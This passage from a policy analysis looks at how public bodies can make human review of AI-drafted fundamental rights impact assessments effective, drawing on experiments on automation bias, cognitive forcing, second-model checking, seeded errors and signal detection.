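A false FRIA may also go unnoticed. Agenda Digitale's *AI Act, perché la Fria diventa centrale per i diritti fondamentali* describes the FRIA as a self-assessment with no required external check. An authority with a few dozen staff and thousands of notifications would probably examine one only after a complaint.

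*Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* (Riehle, 2026) summarises the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA)'s conclusion that self-assessments are often insufficient, partly because organisations may do no more than the minimum. FRA also found that organisations rely heavily on human oversight to reduce risks, although oversight may fail if operators trust the system too much or miss its errors.

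### Whether a duty of oversight can do harm

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks such duties can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms. He argues that the policies assume people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, while research shows that they often cannot. Oversight then gives little protection, but the promise of it makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. When something goes wrong, the front-line employee who failed to intervene takes the blame instead of the officials who chose the system.

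His argument applies to an impact assessment in two ways. The city's FRIA can list "a recruiter reviews each score" as the safeguard for carers, and the head of personnel can approve the software because of that line. The recruiter may in turn assume that the software is fair because it has passed an assessment. Each would then be relying on a check that the other may not have made.

The experiments on reviewers only partly support Green's premise. Shaw and Nave's participants were more likely to reject wrong advice when they received rewards and feedback, so people's failure to catch errors can be reduced. But no rule in the table above requires organisations to give reviewers rewards or feedback.

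A legal duty at least establishes who is responsible. The Dutch authority could fine Uber because Article 22 made the lack of a human reviewer an offence. Without it, the drivers might have had to prove that each suspension was wrong, using data that Uber held. The duty also fell on the company, so Uber could not pass the fine to a member of staff. Green's concern about blame applies most strongly where the rule names the individual reviewer. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control.

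Green wants to move responsibility to the institution, which would have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works, then submit both to public review before deployment. Under his proposal, the city could not write "a recruiter reviews each score" in its FRIA unless it could show that recruiters catch the software's mistakes. By extension, it would need similar evidence about the officials who check a model's drafts. This would be expensive, and a small authority might never manage it for a single product. Green would probably accept that outcome, since he thinks some systems should not go into use.

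Current practice falls well short of that standard. In its draft impact assessment for the new guidance, the ICO (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

Some financial regulators have also begun to doubt that requiring a person in each decision is the right approach. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested in May 2026 that retaining overall accountability matters more. This fits British banking well, because its rules already make named senior managers answerable for particular parts of the business.

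It would be harder to apply to the city. A bank's losses show up in its accounts, and its supervisor will ask who was in charge, but an omission from a FRIA has no consequences that the city can see. The head of personnel could be fully accountable for the assessment on paper and never have to explain leaving out the carers, unless someone outside the personnel office has the means to discover the omission and a reason to look.

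## Ways of organising the review so that people judge for themselves

An organisation can arrange its review so that someone has the means to find mistakes in a machine-drafted assessment and a reason to look for them. It can change the order in which the reviewer sees the material, what the language model does, who takes part, and the reviewer's power to act.

Researchers have tested few of these arrangements on impact assessments. Most of the evidence comes from studies of people picking ingredients, editing AI-written drafts or looking for faults in a chatbot. It suggests which arrangements might work for the city, but not how well.

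| Arrangement | Error it mainly addresses | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer lists harms before seeing the model's list | Omission | Other tasks; interviews about AHA! |
| The model questions a human draft | Both kinds | Privacy assessments (as one part of Privy); AI-assisted writing |
| Each claim links to evidence | Commission | Other tasks |
| Two people assess separately, then compare | Omission | Audits of a chatbot |
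| A second model checks the first | Commission | Audits of computer code |
| Affected people and outside experts take part | Omission | Audits by users; individual cases |
| The organisation publishes the assessment | Both kinds | Individual cases |
| The reviewer can stop a launch and is not paid by its speed | An error that the reviewer sees but accepts | Puzzles and quizzes (rewards only); individual cases |

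### Listing harms before seeing the model's list

Under this arrangement, the personnel officer writes down every affected group and harm she can think of, saves the list, and only then opens the model's list. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they can accept an automated suggestion. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where doctors pause and use checklists before making a diagnosis.

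In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to advice from AI. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in each meal, then a substitute with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. In most versions of the task, a simulated AI made suggestions, and it picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

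In the ordinary versions, the suggestion appeared at once with an explanation. In the three forcing versions, people had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it. The table gives the results for picking the right ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
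| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy people lost when the AI misled them. People subject to forcing still followed almost half of the AI's wrong suggestions, and did worse on those meals than people without AI. The three versions of forcing gave similar results, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait.

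People rated the forcing versions as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though those differences were not statistically significant. Across the whole experiment, the people who most liked or trusted the system did worse when it was wrong. Complaints from the city's staff about having to write their own list first would therefore be weak evidence that the step is useless.

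The benefit depended partly on what psychologists call need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped people with high and low scores about equally to find the ingredient. On the harder task of also choosing the best substitute, it raised the share of correct answers from 2% to 11% among high scorers, but only from 3% to 6% among low scorers, an increase that could be due to chance. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* suggests that people in high-stakes jobs may be more inclined to effortful thinking, but the city can't assume this of the people handling its paperwork.

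Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatry, and three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. Rating the risk a person poses is arguably closer to an impact assessment than choosing ingredients is. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes a gentler method, showing people only part of the explanation for an AI's answer. In two studies, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. People were less likely to accept wrong answers with partial explanations than with none, but according to *AI Watchdog*, partial explanations worked less well than showing the complete solution.

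*Who Does What?*, a study of the roles people give language models in decisions, mentions research in which cognitive forcing made automation bias worse. It also mentions the "alert fatigue" of doctors who see too many warnings. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) points out that most experiments lasted a single session. An officer on her thirtieth assessment might type three familiar harms just to reach the model's list.

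Even then, the officer can keep everything on both lists, whereas the people in the meal experiment had to settle on one answer. Her own list stays in the file even if she accepts the model's without much thought. The nine professionals who tried AHA! worked in this order, and all of them felt that the model's list added harms they would have missed. The step takes perhaps an hour, and it doesn't help returning carers if they appear on neither list.

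The evidence for training, which looks like a cheaper alternative, is uneven. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes one trial in which mental health professionals made fewer diagnostic errors after training in common biases, and another in which similar training did not help medical students. *A Forensic Science-Based Model* (2025), an article on bias among mental health experts who advise courts, argues that experts need structured, external safeguards as well as self-awareness. The film about automation bias that could satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act would offer self-awareness but no such safeguards.

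### Having the model ask questions

The city can also reverse the roles by having the officer write the assessment and using the model to critique it. For example, the model could generate questions about who reads the applications below the cut-off, or how the officer knows that the software ignores age. A model that only generates questions can't put a false statement into the draft, and its omissions do less damage because the officer did not start from its list. Privy used questions in this way for mitigations, and the experts rated the resulting plans higher. However, the study did not separate the effect of the questions from that of the other suggestions.

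In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of question, separately and together. They gave 214 people writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews, along with an AI's plan and draft for each. Three of the five tasks contained planted errors. Before judging the draft, one group answered questions about the assumptions behind each step of the plan, and another considered what would happen if a key step changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

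The group that examined assumptions accepted flawed drafts least often, but the difference was significant only in comparison with the "what if" group, not with the group that got no questions. After Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group had lower odds of judging a draft correctly than the group without questions. They conclude that questions about assumptions are the better choice. This is fair as a comparison of the two kinds of question, but it does not show that either works better than a review without questions.

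The questions did not measurably increase people's mental effort. People found the "what if" questions more helpful, but as in the Privy study, their opinions were a poor guide to results. If the city uses questions, they should be about specific assumptions ("the draft assumes that a recruiter opens every application"), and the city should require written answers, which someone else can check later.

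### Linking every claim to evidence

A model can also give reasons for what it writes. Reasons alone may make a reviewer more confident without making her more accurate, because she may take any explanation as a sign that the model is competent.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against what they stand to gain. In five studies with 731 people, the difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how much people over-relied on the AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that some earlier studies found no benefit because their explanations didn't make checking easier.

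Suppose the city's draft states that the software does not use age. The explanation "the supplier designed the product to be fair" does not help the officer check this. With a link to the supplier's list of data fields, she can check it in a minute, and she may notice that the list includes the year each applicant left school, which indicates their age. No document settles the claim that "carers face no particular risk", so she would have to test the software or talk to carers.

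Evidence from medicine also suggests that explanations give reviewers only modest protection against a model's errors. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, a systematically biased AI model lowered clinicians' accuracy by over 11 percentage points, and by about nine when it also explained its predictions.

The city could borrow a stricter rule from psychiatrists who write reports for courts. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* describes professional guidance that tells them to separate verified from unverified information, document omissions, and connect their data explicitly to their opinions. In the city's assessment, each factual claim would carry its source and either the name of the person who checked it or the words "supplier's statement, not checked". Someone who had to put their name beside the invented book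 in Deloitte's report would probably have looked it up. At three minutes a claim, a draft with forty claims takes two hours to check.

### Dividing the work between people and AI

These arrangements give the model different jobs, and the choice of job matters. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 study of this, in which 71 students looked for harmful or misleading answers from a shopping chatbot. Each student worked for 12 minutes without help and 12 minutes with three AI assistants. The first assistant proposed test messages, the second flagged possible failures in the chatbot's replies, and the third drafted a report. The students decided which messages to send and what to submit.

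With the assistants' help, the average student succeeded in 14.2% of attempts, up from 4.0%, and tried 3.3 different strategies, up from 2.5. The students themselves judged whether an attempt had succeeded, so the assistants may have influenced the success rate by changing those judgements as well as by improving the attempts.

The proposals gave ideas to people who had none, but six students said the proposals also limited their thinking. Students could still choose, edit or ignore the proposals, and 21 of the 71 students used none. With the finished judgements and drafts, however, the students' category matched the second assistant's 96% of the time when it flagged a failure, and they submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports without changing a word.

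The 96% does not show that students agreed with every flag. The assistant flagged 275 replies and students counted 51 attempts as successes, so they kept its category on at least 213 replies without recording a success. They may have rejected its verdict but left its label in place. If so, the labels in the final record came from software, even where a student had reached her own judgment.

The study can't separate the effects of the three assistants, and its participants were beginners with 12 minutes, who may behave differently from officials with a legal duty. But the results favour giving the city's model tasks, such as proposing groups of applicants, where a person still has to choose or develop something. The form should leave severity, likelihood and the conclusion blank for a person to fill in.

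### Two people working separately

The same study supports using more than one assessor. Students working without AI tried an average of only 2.5 strategies each, but together they tried every strategy on the researchers' list.

In an impact assessment, two people would each list groups and harms without seeing the other's list, then meet to combine their lists. If the second person started from the first one's list, she would have much the same problem as someone who starts from a model's. Suppose each has a 40% chance of listing returning carers. If their chances are independent, at least one will list them 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). If they have the same training and share an office, the figure could be close to 40%, so the second assessor should come from another department.

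When they compare lists, they should keep any harm that only one of them named unless they can write down a reason to drop it. They shouldn't average the lists, because the carers might appear on only one. If they disagree about severity, the file should keep both ratings. Park and colleagues built their system this way so that anyone reading the results can see where the person and the AI disagreed. This roughly doubles the time spent on this step. Its value for impact assessments is an inference, since the students were testing a chatbot.

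### Asking a second model to check the first

A second model costs much less than a second person, but it is an independent check only if it examines the first model's claims instead of accepting them. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, October 2026) tested something similar. Language models looked for security flaws in computer code using notes from an analysis program, some of which the researchers had falsified. The falsified notes said either that a missing safety check was present (a false assurance) or that an existing check was missing (a false alarm).

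One model, deepseek-chat, recognised 75% of the flawed pieces of code when the notes were true and 64% when they contained false assurances. False alarms raised its accuracy on code without the flaw from 67% to 79%, because it responded by looking for the check and found it. Liu and Gao repeated the test on seven newer models. False assurances significantly lowered detection in four of them, by 13 to 19 percentage points, while false alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any model they tested.

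The models mostly missed false assurances because they did not check them. In its ordinary audits, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When the researchers had it check each claim directly, it refuted 76% of the false assurances.

The most dangerous sentences in the city's draft are assurances too, such as "recruiters read every application". If the city gives a second model the whole draft and asks for comments, the model may well accept these assurances. Choosing a model from a different company would not necessarily help, since models from several companies showed the same tendency. The comparison is imperfect because the notes came from a conventional program and the code itself contained the evidence. The city would have to supply the equivalent evidence, such as the software's logs.

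Telling the models to be careful did not work reliably. Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised detection by 18 points in one set of code, but by only 7 points in another, which could have been chance. Printing the line of code that contradicted a false note did not help either. Checking every claim in a separate request before the audit worked better, raising deepseek-chat's detection from 54% to 66% on new code. For a second model, the rise from 78% to 84% was not significant.

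The city could have a second model compare each claim with its source in a separate step and list the contradictions for a person. It should not let the model delete warnings, because deepseek-chat also wrongly rejected 45% of the true concerns it checked.

None of this finds what the draft leaves out, since the second model has no claim to check about a group the draft doesn't mention. Having both models write lists of risks would help only a little with the risks that models usually miss. In PIA-Bench, models missed 91.2% of documented risks about access, correction and redress. If two models each missed these risks at that rate independently, both would miss about 83% of them (0.912 × 0.912), and models with similar blind spots would both miss more.

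### Consulting affected people and publishing the result

A returning carer knows her own situation first-hand, so consulting her is the most direct way to find what the assessors overlooked. According to Park and colleagues, earlier research found that everyday users notice failures experts miss, especially those that arise only in particular circumstances. Companies have drawn on this. In 2021, for example, Twitter invited the public to look for bias in its image-cropping program.

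Those users could see what the system did, but a rejected applicant sees only a rejection. A meeting in which she comments on a description of the software would leave much of what she knows unused. The city could instead let participants enter invented applications in a trial version, change one detail at a time, and see the scores. Outside experts add different knowledge. An employment lawyer could correct the rights that AFRIA misnamed, and a carers' organisation would know how its members describe their career gaps.

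Consultation is expensive. Data & Society's method requires two sessions with each affected group, and the city should pay people for their time. The people who accept an invitation may also differ from those who don't. The evidence that consultation improves impact assessments comes from arguments and individual cases, such as the highway in Corpus Christi, not from controlled comparisons.

Publishing the assessment lets people the city did not think to invite review it. An outside reader found the invented references in the Deloitte report, and a carers' organisation could likewise notice that the list of affected groups omits its members. For this to work, the city has to publish the list, the evidence for the main claims, and its replies to objections. A summary stating that it "considered all relevant groups" would give readers nothing to check. The city should also publish before it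 signs the contract, while an objection can still change the decision.

The main drawback may be that people are less candid. One participant in the Privy study expected developers to keep such reports even from their own managers, and people may write even less if they expect a journalist to read them. The city could reduce this risk by publishing the assessment under the organisation's name and keeping the assessors' separate lists internal, though available to auditors and regulators.

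### Giving the reviewer the power to stop a launch

NaviHealth's case managers saw the algorithm's errors and followed it anyway, so better lists or links would not have helped them. A reviewer in that position needs the authority to withhold approval and a manager who does not penalise her for objecting.

Incentives also affect whether people admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to withhold an answer, even though the advice was usually wrong. When people were rewarded for accuracy, they consulted the AI less, withheld judgement somewhat more often and answered more accurately. This fits Shaw and Nave's result with rewards and feedback, where the improvement was also only partial.

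The city's sign-off form should let the reviewer approve, reject, or choose "not enough information", which would stop the purchase until someone supplied the missing information. The reviewer should work outside the personnel office, which wants the software, and her appraisal should not depend on how many assessments she completes or how fast. The city can't easily reward her for accuracy, because it seldom learns whether her decisions were right.

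This arrangement will cause delays and sometimes block a harmless system, since a reviewer who faces no consequences for delay may refuse too often. The city's chief executive could have the power to overrule her, but only in writing and with published reasons. The case for giving reviewers this authority rests on NaviHealth and similar cases, because the experiments tested rewards, not the power to stop anything.

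### A procedure for the city

The table combines the arrangements for the hiring software. All the steps come before the city signs the contract.

| Step | Who | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the system | Personnel officer | Watches recruiters use a trial version and records who opens which applications; a model may summarise the supplier's manual |
| 2. List harms | Personnel officer and an equality officer from another department, separately | Write down groups and harms without a model, save both lists, then combine them |
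| 3. Consult | Both officers, with applicants and an outside expert | Try invented applications in the trial version and add harms to the list |
| 4. Add the model's list | Personnel officer | Has a model write its own list from the description; keeps what is new and gives a reason for leaving anything out |
| 5. Write the assessment | Personnel officer; both officers for the ratings | Drafts the text with a source for every factual claim; both rate severity and likelihood separately |
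| 6. Question the draft | A model, then the personnel officer | The model asks about specific assumptions; she answers in writing |
| 7. Check the claims | A second model, then the equality officer | The model compares each claim with its source; the officer opens the source of every assurance herself |
| 8. Decide | A reviewer outside the personnel office | Approves, rejects, or stops the purchase for lack of information |
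| 9. Publish | The reviewer's office | Releases the assessment, the objections and the replies, and allows time for comments before the contract |

Suppose neither officer thinks of returning carers in step 2. In step 3, a woman who spent six years caring for a parent enters two applications that are identical except that one shows the six-year career gap, and the software scores that one below the cut-off. The equality officer adds carers to the list. In step 5, the personnel officer looks up how many past applicants had such gaps, which gives the likelihood rating a basis that AFRIA's ratings never had. In step 7, the equality officer checks the sentence "recruiters read every application" against the software's log and finds that nobody opened the applications below the cut-off. The reviewer then refuses approval until the supplier removes the length of career gaps from the data and the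 city shows with a new trial that the scores have changed.

This would take far longer than editing a model's draft. If the procedure took 60 hours of staff time, an invented but plausible figure, thirty assessments a year would take 1,800 hours, or roughly one full-time post. The city could reserve the full procedure for systems that rank or reject people. If ten of the thirty systems did so, their assessments would take 600 hours a year.

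The whole sequence is untested, and its combined benefit may be smaller than the sum of the benefits of each step. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, people who answered both sets of questions did not do measurably better than those who answered one. A city that lacks the resources for every step could drop the second model first and have the equality officer check the most important assurances herself. It should keep the separate lists and the consultation for as long as it can, because most of the other steps test only what someone has already written down.

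## Measuring whether the review catches errors

The city could write the whole procedure into its rules, collect every signature, and still approve an assessment that leaves out returning carers. A legal commentary published by Mondaq helps explain this by distinguishing three things that organisations call a "control". The stated control is the rule, for example "an equality officer checks every assurance". The operating control is what makes the rule work in practice, such as the officer's access to the software's logs, the time she has, and her freedom to object. The evidence of operation is the record that she did the work.

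An organisation can require human review and record that it happened without having much of a process for ensuring that someone considers the case. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring manager who clicks to reject a candidate because an automated process gave a low score. A log would record a human action even though nobody had weighed up the application. An officer's signature on a machine-drafted assessment has the same weakness, since it doesn't show what she read or why she agreed.

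Fuller records would show what the officer checked, but not what she missed. To learn whether her review catches errors, the city needs some cases whose errors it already knows.

### What the usual indicators miss

The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of drafts that reviewers change or reject. It mixes three quantities:

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the share of drafts with a serious error, c is the share of those drafts in which reviewers catch it, and f is the share of sound drafts that they change anyway. The city can observe only the overall override rate. A low rate may mean that the drafts are good (a small e) or that nobody reads them properly (a small c). If the city buys a better drafting model, e should fall, but c will fall too if reviewers relax as the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study did. Both changes would lower the override rate, but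 a fall in c would mean that reviewers were missing a larger share of the serious errors.

The figure is more useful when reviewers also record their reasons. The ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* treats analysis of why and how often reviewers accept or reject an output as a key part of monitoring. It also says reviewers should be able to explain both their acceptances and their rejections. Many forms would fall short of this because they require a reason only for an override, which also makes approval the quicker choice.

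Some good objections are also hard to record on a form. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority (AP), describes a hypothetical assessor who interviews a job applicant and finds him a weak leader. If an algorithm has given him a 9 for leadership, she may start to doubt her own judgement, because her impression is harder to explain than a number.

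Time per review can identify inadequate reviews but cannot confirm thorough ones. An officer who signs a draft with forty claims after ten minutes cannot have checked them all, but one who signs after two hours may have checked them or may have left the file open during a meeting.

The amount of editing is just as ambiguous. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how far a final text differs from its draft with the normalised edit distance, roughly the number of changes divided by the length of the text. If the officer adds a 60-word paragraph about carers to a 10,000-word draft, she changes 0.6% of it. A colleague who rewrites every sentence in the city's house style might change 30% without altering any findings.

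Ibrahim and colleagues also point out that agreement alone does not show whether a reviewer relied on the AI or had already reached the same view herself. Some experiments therefore record people's first answers and count how often they switch. The city's officers save their own lists of harms before they open the model's, so the city could easily count the harms an officer dropped after seeing the model's list. It would still have to find out whether she was right to drop them.

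High agreement between two reviewers doesn't show that they catch errors, because two people who approve nearly everything will nearly always agree. If each rejects a random 5% of drafts without reading any, they will agree on 90.5% of them (0.95² + 0.05²).

### Planting omissions on purpose

A seeded error is a known mistake that the organisation places in a reviewer's material. To make one, the city could take a finished assessment in which consultation had revealed the harm to carers, delete the mention of that harm, and give the altered version to an officer who has not seen the original. The officer has caught the error if she asks about people with career gaps.

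Suppose a national agency reviews 1,000 machine-drafted assessments a year, 80 of which omit a material harm. Its reviewers catch 25% of these omissions, so they correct 20 drafts and let 60 through. They also change 30 sound drafts. The override rate is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%.

The agency knows about the 50 changes, but it does not know that 80 drafts were defective. It now seeds 40 other drafts with known omissions, and the reviewers catch 10. The estimated catch rate is 10 ÷ 40 = 25%. Because 40 is a small sample, the agency should also calculate a 95% interval, for example with Wilson's formula:

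interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.25, n = 40 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from about 14% to 40%. This is wide, but it rules out the reviewers catching most omissions. With four times as many seeds and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to about 19% to 32%.

The agency can also estimate how many real omissions its reviewers missed. If they corrected 20 and catch about a quarter of all omissions, there were about 20 ÷ 0.25 = 80, of which 60 remain. Using the two ends of the interval instead of a quarter, about 30 or about 120 would remain.

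No one could have learned any of this from the override rate. The table compares the agency (A) with two others that have the same rate.

| Agency | Drafts lacking a harm | Caught | Sound drafts changed | Override rate | Omissions released | Expected catches among 40 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 30 | 5% | 60 | 10 |
| B | 50 | 48 | 2 | 5% | 2 | 38 |
| C | 80 | 0 | 50 | 5% | 80 | 0 |

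Agency B has excellent reviewers, while those at agency C tinker with the wording and find nothing that matters.

A city with thirty assessments a year can't run a test on this scale. If it plants an omission in each of three drafts and the officer catches all three, that proves little, because an officer who catches only half of all omissions would do the same one time in eight. Several cities could share a set of altered assessments and pool their results, or an officer could work through a batch of old cases once a year, though she would know it was a test.

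Whoever plants an omission in a draft to test the review must keep a list of the altered drafts and restore each one before anyone acts on it. Otherwise the test could lead the city to approve a harmful system.

### Artificial threats in baggage and the problem of rare targets

Airports have used seeded errors for years. A bomb almost never passes through a checkpoint, so a screener could work for a whole career without learning whether she would notice one. Threat image projection inserts an X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The screener gets immediate feedback, and the system records the share of artificial threats she detects. At many airports in Europe, a screener whose detection rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before screening bags again.

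In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found that screeners at one European airport detected an average of 88% of artificial threat images. They then had 51 professional screeners rate 600 of these images. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. The share was 65% for images of loose items in a tray and 8% for images of bags.

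If screeners recognise the tests on duty, the 88% partly measures their skill at spotting inserted pictures. The ratings don't show how often this happens, because the raters knew that every image was artificial. Overall, only 14% of the images looked artificial to them. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the system still serves its purpose but needs better images. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% among baggage screeners. That figure comes from different conditions and doesn't refute the 88%, but an organisation should not assume that a good score on planted cases carries over to real ones.

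In one laboratory simulation of baggage screening, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people who rarely encounter a target become less willing to report one, decide sooner that there is none, and look at fewer objects.

Planted targets can reduce the low-prevalence effect. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a letter T among Ls when only one display in ten contained a T. The students found more of these Ts, with no measurable rise in false alarms, when the researchers added 50 displays with a known T and told them afterwards where it was.

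In a second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were Ts, the students got better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment may explain this result, because students looked first at the letters that resembled the target planted most often and did not inspect more letters overall.

A city officer who has seen three drafts that leave out carers may therefore learn to look for carers and still overlook applicants with foreign qualifications, so the planted omissions need to vary. The comparison with finding a T on a screen has limits, because the T is visible to anyone who looks in the right place, while a missing group appears nowhere in the draft.

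Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, are more doubtful that planted targets improve performance. In Victoria, Australia, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third decides when they disagree. Chen and Howe simulated this with young volunteers and compared it with having one person read each image and spend the time saved on images with planted targets. The planted targets raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%.

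In the first of two experiments, volunteers took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that an image was clear in the new arrangement, compared with 13.5 seconds in the old one. Across both experiments, they tended to find more targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they had become better at telling the images apart. Chen and Howe advise against a clinical trial.

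To match their 44%, the agency with 1,000 drafts would need to add more than 600 altered ones. Adding 40 raises the share of defective drafts only from 8% to 11.5%. Seeding is therefore a practical way to measure a review, but using it to improve one would take many more altered drafts and has not been shown to work.

### A second review that starts from nothing

Seeded errors test only for mistakes that someone thought to plant. A blind re-review can find omissions that nobody expected. In it, a second reviewer assesses a random sample of cases without knowing what the first reviewer decided. To guard against anchoring, the second reviewer should start from the supplier's documents and the software itself, and read the approved assessment only after recording their own findings. Meta audits its automatic clearances, which is a form of re-review, but it has not published the results.

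In the agency's example, 60 of the 1,000 released assessments, or 6%, still omit a harm. A random sample of 50 would contain about three of these and have a 95% chance of containing at least one. If the second reviewer catches only half of such omissions, the chance that she finds any falls to 78%. Finding no omissions in 50 re-reviews is therefore weak evidence that the first reviews were sound.

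The second reviewer may also have the same blind spots as the first. Chen and Howe cite research in which two searchers tended to miss the same targets, though Becker and colleagues describe the evidence on double reading as mixed. The risk of shared blind spots is another reason to choose someone from outside the office, such as a member of a carers' organisation.

Two independent lists also allow a rough estimate of how many harms both people missed, using a method that biologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose the personnel officer lists 12 harms from the hiring software, the equality officer lists 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. The officers found 16 different harms between them, so they missed about four. The estimate assumes that each officer is equally likely to find a harm whether or not the other found it. If both tend to overlook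 the same harms, the true number missed is higher. The city's procedure already produces the two lists, so the calculation needs no extra data.

### Comparing the assessment with what happened

The most direct check is to wait and see which harms occur. A year after the city starts using the hiring software, it could compare how often applicants with and without career gaps reach a recruiter. If 6% of those with gaps and 22% of those without reach one, and the assessment never mentioned carers, the review missed a material harm.

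The city has to seek out such figures. The ICO tells organisations to record whether people contested an automated decision and whether the decision changed, and to analyse the results. But carers who never learn why the software rejected them would not appear in that record.

Outcomes can also make a good review look bad. If the assessment warned about career gaps and the supplier removed them from the data, the harm may never occur, and someone comparing the warning with the outcome could mistake the warning for a false alarm. The city should therefore check whether anyone acted on a warning before counting it as wrong. Even then, the city would learn about errors a year too late for the applicants concerned, so it still needs faster tests.

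### What the ICO advises on testing reviewers

The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, covers much of what a testing programme needs. The ICO expects organisations to write a test plan that sets the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable level of error. They should also log each override with its reasons, report the results to senior management, give reviewers a manageable caseload, and be able to review decisions again, for instance if a reviewer proves unreliable.

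The ICO suggests "mystery shopping exercises" with deliberately misleading information, apparently to see whether the reviewer will disagree with the AI. This is the closest it comes to suggesting seeded errors. It lists the exercises as an option to consider, not among the ways to meet its expectations, and sets no number of tests or pass mark.

Under the guidance, reviewers' decisions may also count in law as solely automated if monitoring shows that they routinely agree with a system and they cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output. The ICO wrote this before the 2025 reform, but its *What is ADM?* (2026) keeps the same basic test.

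Testing a sample does not replace the reviews themselves. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*, a law firm's summary of the 2026 draft guidance, reports that ad hoc spot checks are insufficient because they leave some decisions unchecked. Neither this advice nor the law behind it covers the official who signs an impact assessment, but the city could still use the test plan almost unchanged.

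### How a test can mislead

Traces left elsewhere in the draft can give away a planted omission. If the city deletes carers from the list of affected groups but leaves "remove career-gap length" among the mitigations, an attentive officer will notice the mismatch and be credited with a catch, even though a real omission would not have given her that clue. The person preparing the test has to remove every trace, including from the summary. The best test cases are omissions in real drafts that consultation or re-review later exposed, because nobody had to invent them.

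Reviewers will also talk about the tests and learn to recognise them. The city can tell them that tests take place without saying which drafts are altered. Chen and Howe told their volunteers about the planted targets, reasoning that a clinic could not deceive professional radiologists. Announcing the tests may make officers more careful for a while, so the city should spread the tests over the year and be wary of a catch rate measured in the first month.

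A harder problem arises when staff know that someone is counting their catches, because the safest response is to object to more drafts. Signal detection theory, which Chen and Howe used, separates the willingness to object from the ability to tell good drafts from bad ones. It measures the ability as:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts each rate into a position on a normal curve. The invented agency's reviewers catch 25% of omissions and object unnecessarily to 30 of 920 sound drafts, or 3.3%, which gives a d′ of about 1.17. Suppose they start objecting more often and catch 50% of omissions, but also object to about 111 sound drafts, or 12%. Their d′ is the same, so they have become more willing to object but no better at judging drafts.

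The agency might still welcome the change, which would catch 20 more omissions but add 81 unnecessary objections. An unnecessary question about a draft does far less harm than an unnecessary biopsy. But the agency can judge the trade-off only if it counts objections to sound drafts as well as the omissions it catches.

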